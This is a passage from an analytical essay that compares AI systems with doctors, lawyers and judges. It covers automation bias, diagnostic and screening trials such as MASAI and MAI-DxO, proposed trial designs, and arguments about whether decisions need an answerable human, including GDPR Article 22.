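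An earlier American study, led by Sarah Jabbour (2023), found a similar loss. In it, 457 clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure, and Bihorac reports that systematically biased AI predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help. Accurate predictions raised their accuracy by only 2.9 points. At those rates, the AI's help lowers average accuracy if more than about a fifth of its predictions are as bad as the biased ones.

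Both trials contained far more bad advice than a good system would give, so they don't show how much harm automation bias does in ordinary practice. Rare errors may be harder to catch, though. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the health-law scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to make a physician responsible for catching an AI's mistake when the AI was right the last 20 times. A system that errs in 5% of cases has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right, and one that errs in 1% has an 82% chance. A doctor can't tell from such a run which system they are using, and few doctors learn how all their cases turned out.

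Some doctors overrule a machine for reasons unrelated to its reliability. Robert Korom, chief medical officer of Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, has said that clinicians there sometimes ignored an AI's advice because a patient wanted an antibiotic, even though they knew it wasn't needed. Attention to a patient's wishes justified what the 88-year-old's doctor did, but here it leads to a worse decision.

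### When the two do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, in medicine and many other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. Most of those AI systems were far weaker than today's, but the trials by Goh, McDuff and Everett fit the pattern. In each, the AI did better than the person, and the combination never scored higher than the AI alone.

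In one of the experiments, people sorted pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The people who knew birds could apparently tell when to trust themselves, unlike those reading hotel reviews.

A doctor and an AI system can do better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong and the doctor gets 150 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 15 cases and they will disagree in 220. The AI is right in 135 of those, so the doctor must choose correctly in more than 61% of the disagreements to beat it, and perfect choices would cut the errors from 100 to 15. Now suppose they find the same cases hard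 and are both wrong in 80. They disagree in only 90, the doctor must choose correctly in more than 78% of those to beat the AI, and even perfect choices leave 80 errors. A doctor who reads the AI's answer before thinking about the case risks sharing more of its mistakes. This is a reason to have the doctor commit to an opinion first, although Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between having the doctor go first and having the AI go first.

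A clinic can also divide cases between AI and doctors, so that nobody has to judge every AI answer. John Pandolfino, a gastroenterologist at Northwestern University, has patients with acid reflux start their care with an AI model. Those who have warning signs, or whose treatment fails, go on to a doctor. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* reports that he now sees fewer patients, but the ones he sees need his expertise. He concedes that a small minority of patients feel they are getting second-rate care, but patients used to wait up to six months for an appointment.

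The K Health system would suit this arrangement because it made no recommendation when its confidence was low. A clinic could use it for the simple complaints where its confidence is high and send the other fifth to a doctor. This partly departs from the view that professionals should keep the work, since no doctor decides the easy cases. The safety of this division also depends on the rule that sorts the cases. If the system is wrong about a rare disease but its confidence is high, a patient who badly needs a doctor won't be sent to one.

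Training might help doctors judge when a system is reliable, but the evidence is thin. Everyone in the Lahore trial took the same course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. A more promising kind of training would give doctors feedback, perhaps monthly, on how each of their overrides turned out. A doctor who learned that 40 of 50 overrides had made the answer worse would have good reason to make fewer.

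### A trial that could settle the dispute

Scores on written cases can't settle whether professionals should keep the work and use AI, because better records don't always mean better treatment outcomes. Ranji describes a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so we can't learn from it how AI alone would have done.

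Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure patients' health, their experience of care and unintended harm. A decisive version would randomly assign patients to a doctor using AI, to AI alone, to a service that divides cases between those two, or to a doctor with the usual tools. Patients in the AI-alone group would need a way to reach a doctor in an emergency. The researchers should count every patient in the group they were first assigned to, including those the AI declined to advise, because leaving out these hard cases would again make AI alone look better than it is.

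The people judging the outcomes shouldn't know which group a patient was in. They should record whether the patient recovered, whether anyone missed a serious illness, whether the patient took the medicine, and whether the patient came back if things got worse. If the doctor does matter in the way the doorman did, the effect should appear in the last two measures. The doctors should use the best arrangement available and practice with it beforehand, because beating badly prepared doctors wouldn't show that an AI system is better than the service Wachter recommends.

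The trial would have to be far larger than the study of K Health's system, which had 461 patients. If serious harm occurs in 1% of cases in one group and 1.5% in another, researchers need nearly 8,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would take about 31,000 patients, a number that a big telehealth company or a national health service could recruit.

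## The view that some decisions need an answerable person at any level of accuracy

Some doctors and lawyers think a person should make certain decisions even if testing shows that a machine gets better results, such as healthier patients. They argue that we owe a patient or defendant a correct answer and also a person who has considered the case and will take responsibility for the result.

### Owning the decision in medicine

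Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defended this view in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records. They are concerned with the next step, choosing a treatment and therefore the risks that a particular patient should run. They don't think this choice has a single correct answer. Trials and guidelines reflect the kinds of patients researchers studied, and real patients often have several illnesses or different goals. A good doctor will therefore often depart from the technically correct treatment, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

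For example, a blood thinner makes a stroke less likely and serious bleeding more likely. An AI system may estimate both risks better than any doctor, but the estimates don't determine which risk an 85-year-old who often falls should accept. An AI system could explain the options and leave the decision to a patient who is well enough to choose and wants to, but many patients are too ill or would rather have a recommendation.

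Parsons and Rodman also argue that having something at stake changes how a doctor decides. A doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again thinks about how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. Researchers could test whether this improves decisions. It may sometimes make them worse, since a doctor who fears a complaint may order a needless scan. If patients did better with the AI system's choices, the only remaining argument would be that someone should be answerable for the decision whether or not that improves it.

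Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only if the doctor "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome, so a signature isn't enough. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes a case in which a doctor judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's answer may lead to unnecessary treatment, but the doctor's own stake favors agreeing with it, because overruling it means writing a justification and risking liability if the AI is right.

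### Reasons in a court's judgment

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be unacceptable even if its rulings matched a good judge's word for word. In one example, a Martian tracks every particle in the universe and uses this to calculate what a human judge's printer would print. The Martian rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the only truthful answer the Martian can give is that the particles were arranged in a certain way. Asked the same question, a "syntax monster" that predicts rulings from patterns in earlier texts could only describe those patterns.

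Neither answer gives Tom a reason why he ought to pay. A human judge's reason may be bad, but it is at least an attempt to justify the ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that AI systems, like the monster, don't offer this kind of reason because they work from statistical correlations.

The objection applies to only some professional work. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody expects a forecast to have a moral basis. By the same reasoning, it could replace a doctor who makes diagnoses, though perhaps not one who decides which risks an unconscious patient should run.

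Volokh would judge an AI system's opinion by how persuasive it is, regardless of how the system produced it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a persuasive justification is not enough if the decision did not rest on it. This objection matters most when the law allows more than one outcome, as it might when two good parents both want custody of a child. The court can't show the losing parent that its ruling was the only right one, so the ruling's authority depends partly on the court having reached it by weighing reasons.

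The argument is weakest in its claim about what AI systems can do. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that a judge's conscious reasoning is more than the physical processes in the judge's brain, while an algorithm is nothing more than the activity of its circuits. Anyone who thinks that reasoning can arise from neurons needs a further argument to show that it can't arise from computation.

We can at least test what an AI system's rulings depend on. If a ruling changes when we remove an important precedent from the file, but not when we change the defendant's nationality, the system is responding to what is legally relevant. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would call this evidence about behavior only, but our evidence about human judges is not much better. The article itself mentions research suggesting that judges give harsher sentences when they haven't had lunch.

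Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, raises a related doubt about whether machines can make law. A law's authority may depend on people having deliberated about it, so the same text might not be law in the full sense if a machine produced it. By contrast, nobody denies that an operation is surgery when a machine performs it well. Avery leaves the question about law open.

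### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers whether people should have a right to a human decision when a government grants them a benefit or uses force against them. He points out that people choose the data and goals of every algorithm, so every machine decision already involves people. The right therefore has to mean that a person can decide after the machine has assessed the individual.

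His hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until a conscientious employee looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should be able to get a person to review the decision.

Huq replies that human review also introduces errors, much as Emanuel argues about doctors who change an AI system's answer. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 people appeal, including 30 of those wrongly refused. If the reviewer corrects 24 of the 30 wrong refusals but also reverses 34 of the 170 correct ones that were appealed, the number of errors rises from 50 to 60. The people who appeal may also be those with the most money or education, rather than the best cases.

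Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges nearly doubled in some places. Huq acknowledges that such differences don't by themselves prove that the system is flawed. Human review may be worthwhile even when it adds errors overall, if wrongly refusing someone housing is much worse than wrongly granting it.

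Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A welfare applicant may feel humiliated when a powerful stranger judges their failings, and may prefer a machine. He suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" made by a system that the government has properly tested and that respects privacy, equality and due process.

However, Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgment, which include many court rulings. He so far agrees with Ebrahimi Afrouzi about much of what judges do, and his doubts mainly concern predictions that governments make in large numbers, such as who will miss a court date. He was writing about prediction tools, before language models could discuss a moral question at length. That ability weakens a purely technical reason for keeping machines out of moral decisions, but it doesn't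 show that machines should make those decisions.

### Four rights that people run together

Other rights might have helped Taylor just as much as the human decision her case seems to call for. A right to be heard would have let her dispute the record before the agency refused her. An AI system can take a statement, ask questions and check the record again. The agency can test whether the system takes relevant corrections into account by submitting the same case with and without one. This will not satisfy someone who wants a human being to listen, but that person is asking for more than a chance to influence the decision.

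A right to reasons would have let Taylor learn which record counted against her. The explanation would have to be true, because a well-written letter about her income would be useless if the system had refused her over something else. A program that applies fixed rules can report which rule she failed. A language model's account of its own decision is harder to verify, but officials can also hide their real reasons. Governments often give no reasons at all. For example, the US Supreme Court usually doesn't explain why it declines to hear a case.

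A right to appeal requires a second decision-maker who can reverse the first and is unlikely to repeat its mistakes. Another copy of the same AI system would be a poor choice, but a very different system or a person might work. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that every loser would demand a fresh human review, which would make the AI judge redundant. This is a good objection for lawsuits, since nearly every lawsuit has a loser, but it is weaker for benefits claims. If a machine approves 700 of 1,000 claims, people need to review at most 300, even if everyone who was refused appeals.

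Only the right to a human decider rules out a machine by definition, and a quick, free and thorough appeal to a person comes close to satisfying it. But having a human decider from the start doesn't guarantee any of the other rights. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for an AI system to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review and sign each one, and the plan would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee could hardly read the transcript in that time, so a claimant might get a fairer hearing from a machine with a careful human appeal than from the referee.

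### Laws that reserve decisions for people

*The right to human decision* finds that governments with authority over most of the world's population, including those of China, Canada and the United States, have endorsed some form of this right. The best-known binding version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

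Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article therefore often allows a machine to decide first, as long as the person can then appeal to a human.

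Under official guidance, Article 22 doesn't apply if a person has meaningfully reviewed the decision. But Huq notes that the regulation doesn't explain how to judge the quality of a review, and Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* makes the same criticism. An organization therefore has an incentive to add a reviewer who does as little as the guidance permits.

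In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft by the member states did not include the change. The member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before talks on a final text could begin. The original Article 22 remains in force.

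American states have narrower rules. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, but said it could not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. This limit is hard to enforce, because a judge who always follows the score can still write that other factors mattered.

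Illinois passed a law in 2025 that lets licensed therapists use AI for support but bars it from making therapeutic decisions on its own. The ban would still apply even if an AI system became better than the average therapist. The law protects people from bad automated therapy, but it may leave someone who can't find or afford a therapist without help. Huq mentions Woebot, an automated therapist that had between one and two million users, some of whom found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

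### What it can cost to insist on a person

The law professor Cary Coglianese points out in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, that human bureaucracies often treat people coldly and can keep them waiting years for a decision. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to a machine's decision if it is better. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the general argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. But an official with five minutes for each file can't give those considerations much attention either.

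Relying on people can also be dangerous. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which Huq says was far less successful. Because their water was contaminated, residents had good reason to want control over the work, but a lower success rate means digging up more sound pipes before reaching the dangerous ones.

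Requiring an answerable person at any level of accuracy, taken literally, means accepting any number of additional deaths. Suppose doctors' treatment choices lead to 300 avoidable deaths a year in some health service, and an AI system's choices would lead to 200. Requiring a doctor to decide would then result in 100 additional deaths a year. Many people would accept one additional death a year to keep someone answerable for every decision, but far fewer would accept 100. A more plausible version of the view gives great but limited weight to having an answerable person.

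A patient can sometimes choose between a safer machine and a doctor who carries a slightly higher risk but will answer for the decision. A court can't give both parties that choice if one wants an AI ruling next week and the other wants to wait a year for a judge. It also has to enforce its ruling on a loser who may never have agreed to the process, so the case for an answerable person is stronger in court.

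### Where the disagreement is about values

Researchers can study whether doctors with something at stake choose better treatments, whether an AI system's stated reasons match what changes its decisions, and how many errors appeals correct. But evidence can't settle whether a person has a right to human judgment when the outcome would be the same without it.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a new country in which an AI judge applies every law and will tell citizens in advance how it would rule on anything they plan to do. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, ought to welcome this judge because they value predictability most. He thinks the remaining objections are moral. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would reject the AI judge no matter how predictable it was, because its rulings would still lack the right basis.

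The two could agree on every measurement of the AI judge's accuracy and still disagree about whether to appoint it. Huq suspects that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. He may be right about our children, but they could get used to machine decisions even if something worth keeping had been lost.

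## How AI systems and doctors compare

Researchers have compared AI systems with doctors on simulated patients, on old hospital records and, much less often, in the care of real patients. So far, AI systems have outperformed doctors by the widest margin in the studies that least resemble ordinary care.

### How often doctors get the diagnosis wrong

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's figure of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year comes from Singh and colleagues, who combined three earlier studies to produce an estimate for American adults treated outside hospitals. According to Health Imaging, two of the studies used computer searches to find warning signs in medical records, such as an unusual return visit or an abnormal finding related to colorectal cancer that nobody followed up. The third examined consecutive lung cancer cases. Reviewers then read the charts and counted an error if doctors had missed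 an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the available evidence.

Healio's *One in 20 US adults affected by erroneous outpatient diagnoses* (2014) gives the combined rate of outpatient diagnostic errors as 5.08% of adults a year. This rate can't be compared with an AI system's score on a set of test cases, because it counts errors per adult, not per diagnosis. In the lung cancer study, reviewers found errors in 127 of 587 cases, or 22%. Few people get lung cancer, so such errors affect only about 0.013% of adults a year.

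Singh and colleagues thought about half of the 12 million errors could have led to severe harm. Others sometimes drop the "could" when they repeat the figure. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, for example, describes nearly half of the errors as causing serious harm.

Estimates of actual harm are much lower. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites a British study that found 35.6 cases of significant avoidable harm a year for every 100,000 primary-care patients. Diagnostic error accounted for around 60% of them, or about 21. The American estimate implies about 2,500 potentially severe errors per 100,000 adults. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins University researchers that diagnostic errors disable or kill nearly 800,000 Americans a year,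 or roughly 240 per 100,000 people. These studies cover different countries and kinds of care, but much of the gap is probably because the figure of 2,500 counts errors that might do harm, while the other two count harm that occurred.

The figures for emergency departments are even less certain. A US government report estimated that more than 7.4 million patients a year are misdiagnosed there, but the estimate is an extrapolation from four small studies in other countries.

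Doctors make enough mistakes that a more accurate system could prevent a great deal of harm. But none of these estimates can be used as a standard for judging AI, so researchers have to test doctors and AI systems on the same cases.

### Simulated patients

In a trial by Tu and colleagues (2025), actors typed their answers to either AMIE, Google's interviewing system, or a primary care physician. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the physicians. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 90% of cases and among the physicians' in 76%.

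Two later studies of Google models made the task more realistic. Saab and colleagues (2026) added skin photographs, heart recordings and clinical documents. The AI's top three diagnoses included the right one in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for physicians. Liévin and colleagues (2026) simulated care over several visits, with treatment guidelines and lists of drugs to consult. Their AI produced an appropriate plan for the first visit in 95% of cases, versus 72% for the physicians. In all three studies the physicians had to work through a text chat, without hearing or examining the patient.

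Microsoft has tested whether an AI system can decide which facts to collect. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or the AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and releases information on request. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, simulates several doctors who propose and debate diagnoses, taking account of what each test costs.

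The finished study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate on the very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

Park (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases. The AI scored nearly four times as high as these physicians and a little over twice as high as those who could look things up. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) uses the second, fairer comparison and calls the tool more than twice as accurate.

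Even that comparison favors the AI, because hospitals don't normally leave such cases to a generalist. Park reports TechCrunch's criticism that specialists or teams of doctors would handle them. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and the AI's lead on those shrank from 47 points to 33. The Gatekeeper also has the complete file, while a real patient may forget when the pain started. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients.

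### Real hospital records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, with two experienced internists, using the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and each doctor suggested up to five diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

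| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 was right about nine more of them than the first physician. By the time they were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two. The second physician was seven patients behind the first at that point, so the gap between the two doctors was larger than the gap between the first doctor and o1.

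The AI and the doctors had the same text and nothing else. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists what that text contained. The records from arrival gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note and presumed diagnosis. Later records added test results and the treating doctors' reasoning. Two other physicians determined the correct diagnosis from the full record, including follow-up visits, and graded the lists of diagnoses without knowing who had written them. The blinding worked well, since one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94% when asked who wrote a list.

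The study is a fair test of whether o1 or doctors can better interpret a medical record, but it doesn't show how o1 would do without the nurses and doctors who wrote the record. It also included only patients whom the hospital went on to admit, so it can't show how often o1 would suspect a serious illness in someone who could safely go home.

Diagnosis is also only part of emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors mostly decide whom to treat first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient next. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the study doesn't analyze which patients the model gets wrong. On a separate set of teaching cases, an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss,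 not significantly more than the doctors did.

In a *Nature* study, Ferber and colleagues (2026) gave AI more independence. Their system, which used OpenAI models from 2024, worked through past emergency cases in a copy of a hospital's record system and could request examinations and tests. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, of the 311 cases that physicians also attempted, the AI diagnosed 87.8% correctly and the physicians 78.1%, a difference of about 30 cases. The AI also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians.

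The cases covered only eight diagnoses, and the ten physicians came from internal medicine, radiology and the treatment of blood diseases and cancer, not emergency medicine. The simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis, so the answers may have been clearer than a real patient's. Both studies also used records from the same Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Ferber and colleagues took theirs from a public database built from its files. Results might differ at a hospital with different patients or less thorough notes.

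### Harmful advice

A high rate of correct diagnoses doesn't show how dangerous the remaining errors are. The NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues measured this directly. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that, of 31 AI models, the worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases.

Many of the models nevertheless outscored generalist physicians, including physicians who had AI help. Whether a clinic's advice got better or worse after switching to AI could therefore depend on which system it chose. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that safety in NOHARM was only moderately correlated with scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge, so a clinic that bought the model with the best exam results could easily miss the safest one.

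### What patients tell the system

All the records and most of the written cases came from clinicians who had already worked out which facts mattered. This can help AI models a lot. In the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), models that received the whole written case did far better than members of the public who used the same models to assess it.

The 60-point gap could have arisen because people left out an important symptom or because they didn't accept the right condition when the AI suggested it. A system that asks better questions would fix the first problem but not the second.

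Emanuel and Baker-Butler's criticism, that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms, applies mainly to the first. People may well describe their own pain more accurately, but they may also find it harder to accept a frightening answer. The study is a poor estimate of how often real patients would make mistakes, but it is good evidence that a model's score on written cases can be far higher than the score of the people who rely on it.

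K Health's system did better with real patients, but only for common complaints where its confidence was high, so the study doesn't show that an AI interview would work for everyone.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The most informative trial of AI in routine care tested it on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI support, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

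In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says this reduced their reading work by 44%. The standard method needs 200 readings for every 100 women, so a 44% cut leaves 112. About 88 women must therefore have had one reader and 12 had two.

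The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next screening. Radiologists may have missed some of these on the scan, while others grew later. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds.

| | Two radiologists | AI support |
|---|---|---|
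| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 89 | 75 |

The women with AI support had slightly fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93) and no more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, although Lund University reported "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance.

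But higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that many more women benefited. The published figures imply that screening found 76 more cancers with AI support (about 338 versus 262), while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed in the next two years. Some would have grown, and finding them early may have saved lives. Others might never have caused harm, and if so, those women were treated unnecessarily. Lund University says the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many would have become dangerous.

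MASAI shows that AI can replace the second reader for most women, but not that it can replace radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Using AI this way would save much less work in a country where only one radiologist reads each scan.

### How much worse is acceptable?

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin set in advance. Researchers need a margin because finding no significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good. A trial with 50 women in each group would almost never find a significant difference in interval cancers, even if one method missed twice as many.

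Gommers and colleagues set the margin at 20%, so the rate of interval cancers with AI support could be at most 1.2 times the standard rate. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.65 to 1.18. AI support met the margin because the whole range was below 1.2.

At the standard rate, 100,000 women would have 176 interval cancers. At the measured ratio, they would have 21 fewer with AI support, but the confidence interval ranges from 62 fewer to 32 more. Whether that is good enough depends on how large an increase would be acceptable.

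| Margin | Additional interval cancers allowed per 100,000 women | Would MASAI have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No |
| 10% | 18 | No |
| 20% | 35 | Yes |
| 30% | 53 | Yes |

Choosing a margin therefore also means choosing how accurate the AI must be compared with the professional. Someone who thinks AI must do better than the professional wants a margin of zero, while someone who would accept a less accurate system can allow a larger margin if the system saves enough money or time. In MASAI, using AI saved the time of breast radiologists, who are in short supply. If the radiologists use that time to diagnose other patients sooner, the risk of 35 additional interval cancers is easier to justify than if the hospital employs fewer radiologists.

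The 20% margin was hard to meet with so few cancers. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.35, and the AI would have failed. To show that it wasn't more than 20% worse than the standard method, the AI needed an observed result about 11% better.

Using a margin repeatedly can also lower the standard over time. If a hospital replaces its screening method three times, and each new method results in 20% more interval cancers than the one before, the final method will result in 73% more than the original. Each change could pass its own trial if the trial were large enough. Researchers can prevent this by comparing each new method with the original.

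### Better decisions without healthier patients

Trials in Kenya have tested whether AI helps clinicians in ordinary primary care. Topol describes a randomized trial covering nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics, in which an AI consultation tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Ranji describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which AI support improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not lower the rate of treatment failure.

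These results are compatible. Many people who visit a primary-care clinic recover no matter what the clinician decides, and others don't get better because they can't afford the medicine or stop taking it. Suppose 5% of treatments fail, and a wrong choice of treatment causes a fifth of those failures. If AI prevents a third of the wrong choices that lead to failure, the failure rate falls only from 5% to about 4.7%. Researchers would need about 65,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

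A trial that finds no improvement in patients' health may have missed a small one. But an AI system with such a small benefit is harder to justify if it is expensive or introduces new risks. Similarly, a lead of ten percentage points in the diagnostic studies could improve patients' health by much less than ten points.

### A trial of AI working alone

Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of reviewing old records. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess on a study with real patients. EconoTimes describes the study as planned, while Park describes it as already under way. Microsoft presents MAI-DxO as a tool to help clinicians, so the study may not test what happens without a doctor approving its answers.

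The trial described earlier could test this by comparing separate groups for doctors, doctors using AI, AI alone, and a service that divides cases between doctors and AI. It should assign patients to a group before anybody takes their history, so that the AI has to collect the facts itself. It should also include people who turn out to have nothing serious, because a system that sends everyone to hospital would look excellent in a study of only patients who needed to go.

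The researchers would have to choose a margin, the most additional harm they would accept from AI alone. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1% of patients whose doctors use AI, and the true rate with AI alone is the same. With a 50% margin, which allows five additional harmed patients per 1,000, the trial would need about 6,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of passing. With a 20% margin, which allows two, it would need about 39,000. A company paying for the trial has a financial reason to prefer a lenient margin, so a regulator or an independent group that includes patients should set it.

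A poorly run trial of this kind can make an AI system look safer than it is. Suppose AI alone causes serious harm in 1.4% of patients, compared with 1% for doctors using AI. If half of the patients in the AI group also see a doctor, and do as well as patients in the doctors' group, the measured rate for the AI group falls to 1.2% and half of the difference disappears. Researchers should report results both for everyone assigned to the AI group and for those who relied on AI alone, although the second result may be skewed because patients who seek a doctor may be sicker than the rest.

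If the whole confidence interval showed less harm with AI alone, keeping a doctor in those visits would need a justification other than accuracy. If the interval included both more and less harm but stayed within the margin, lower cost or better access could reasonably justify using AI alone. Either result would apply only to the kinds of visits in the trial, so good results with sore throats and urinary infections would be very little evidence about chest pain.

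## How AI systems, lawyers and judges compare

A biopsy or a follow-up visit can often show whether a diagnosis was right, but legal work seldom has such a check. A client can lose despite good advice, and a judge's ruling may be the only official answer. Anyone comparing AI systems with lawyers and judges therefore has to decide what counts as correct before counting mistakes, which is much easier for finding a statute than for deciding a case.

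### Legal research

In legal research, a lawyer works out what the law says on a question and which statutes or cases support the answer. The most direct comparison is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. ChatGPT and three AI legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the questions. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions. They had two weeks and could use anything except generative AI.

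Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) 40%, and appropriateness (whether the answer was clear enough to send to a client) 10%. The lawyers who answered the questions scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Every product beat these lawyers on all three criteria. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialized tools, at 80%, but scored six points below their average on authoritativeness.

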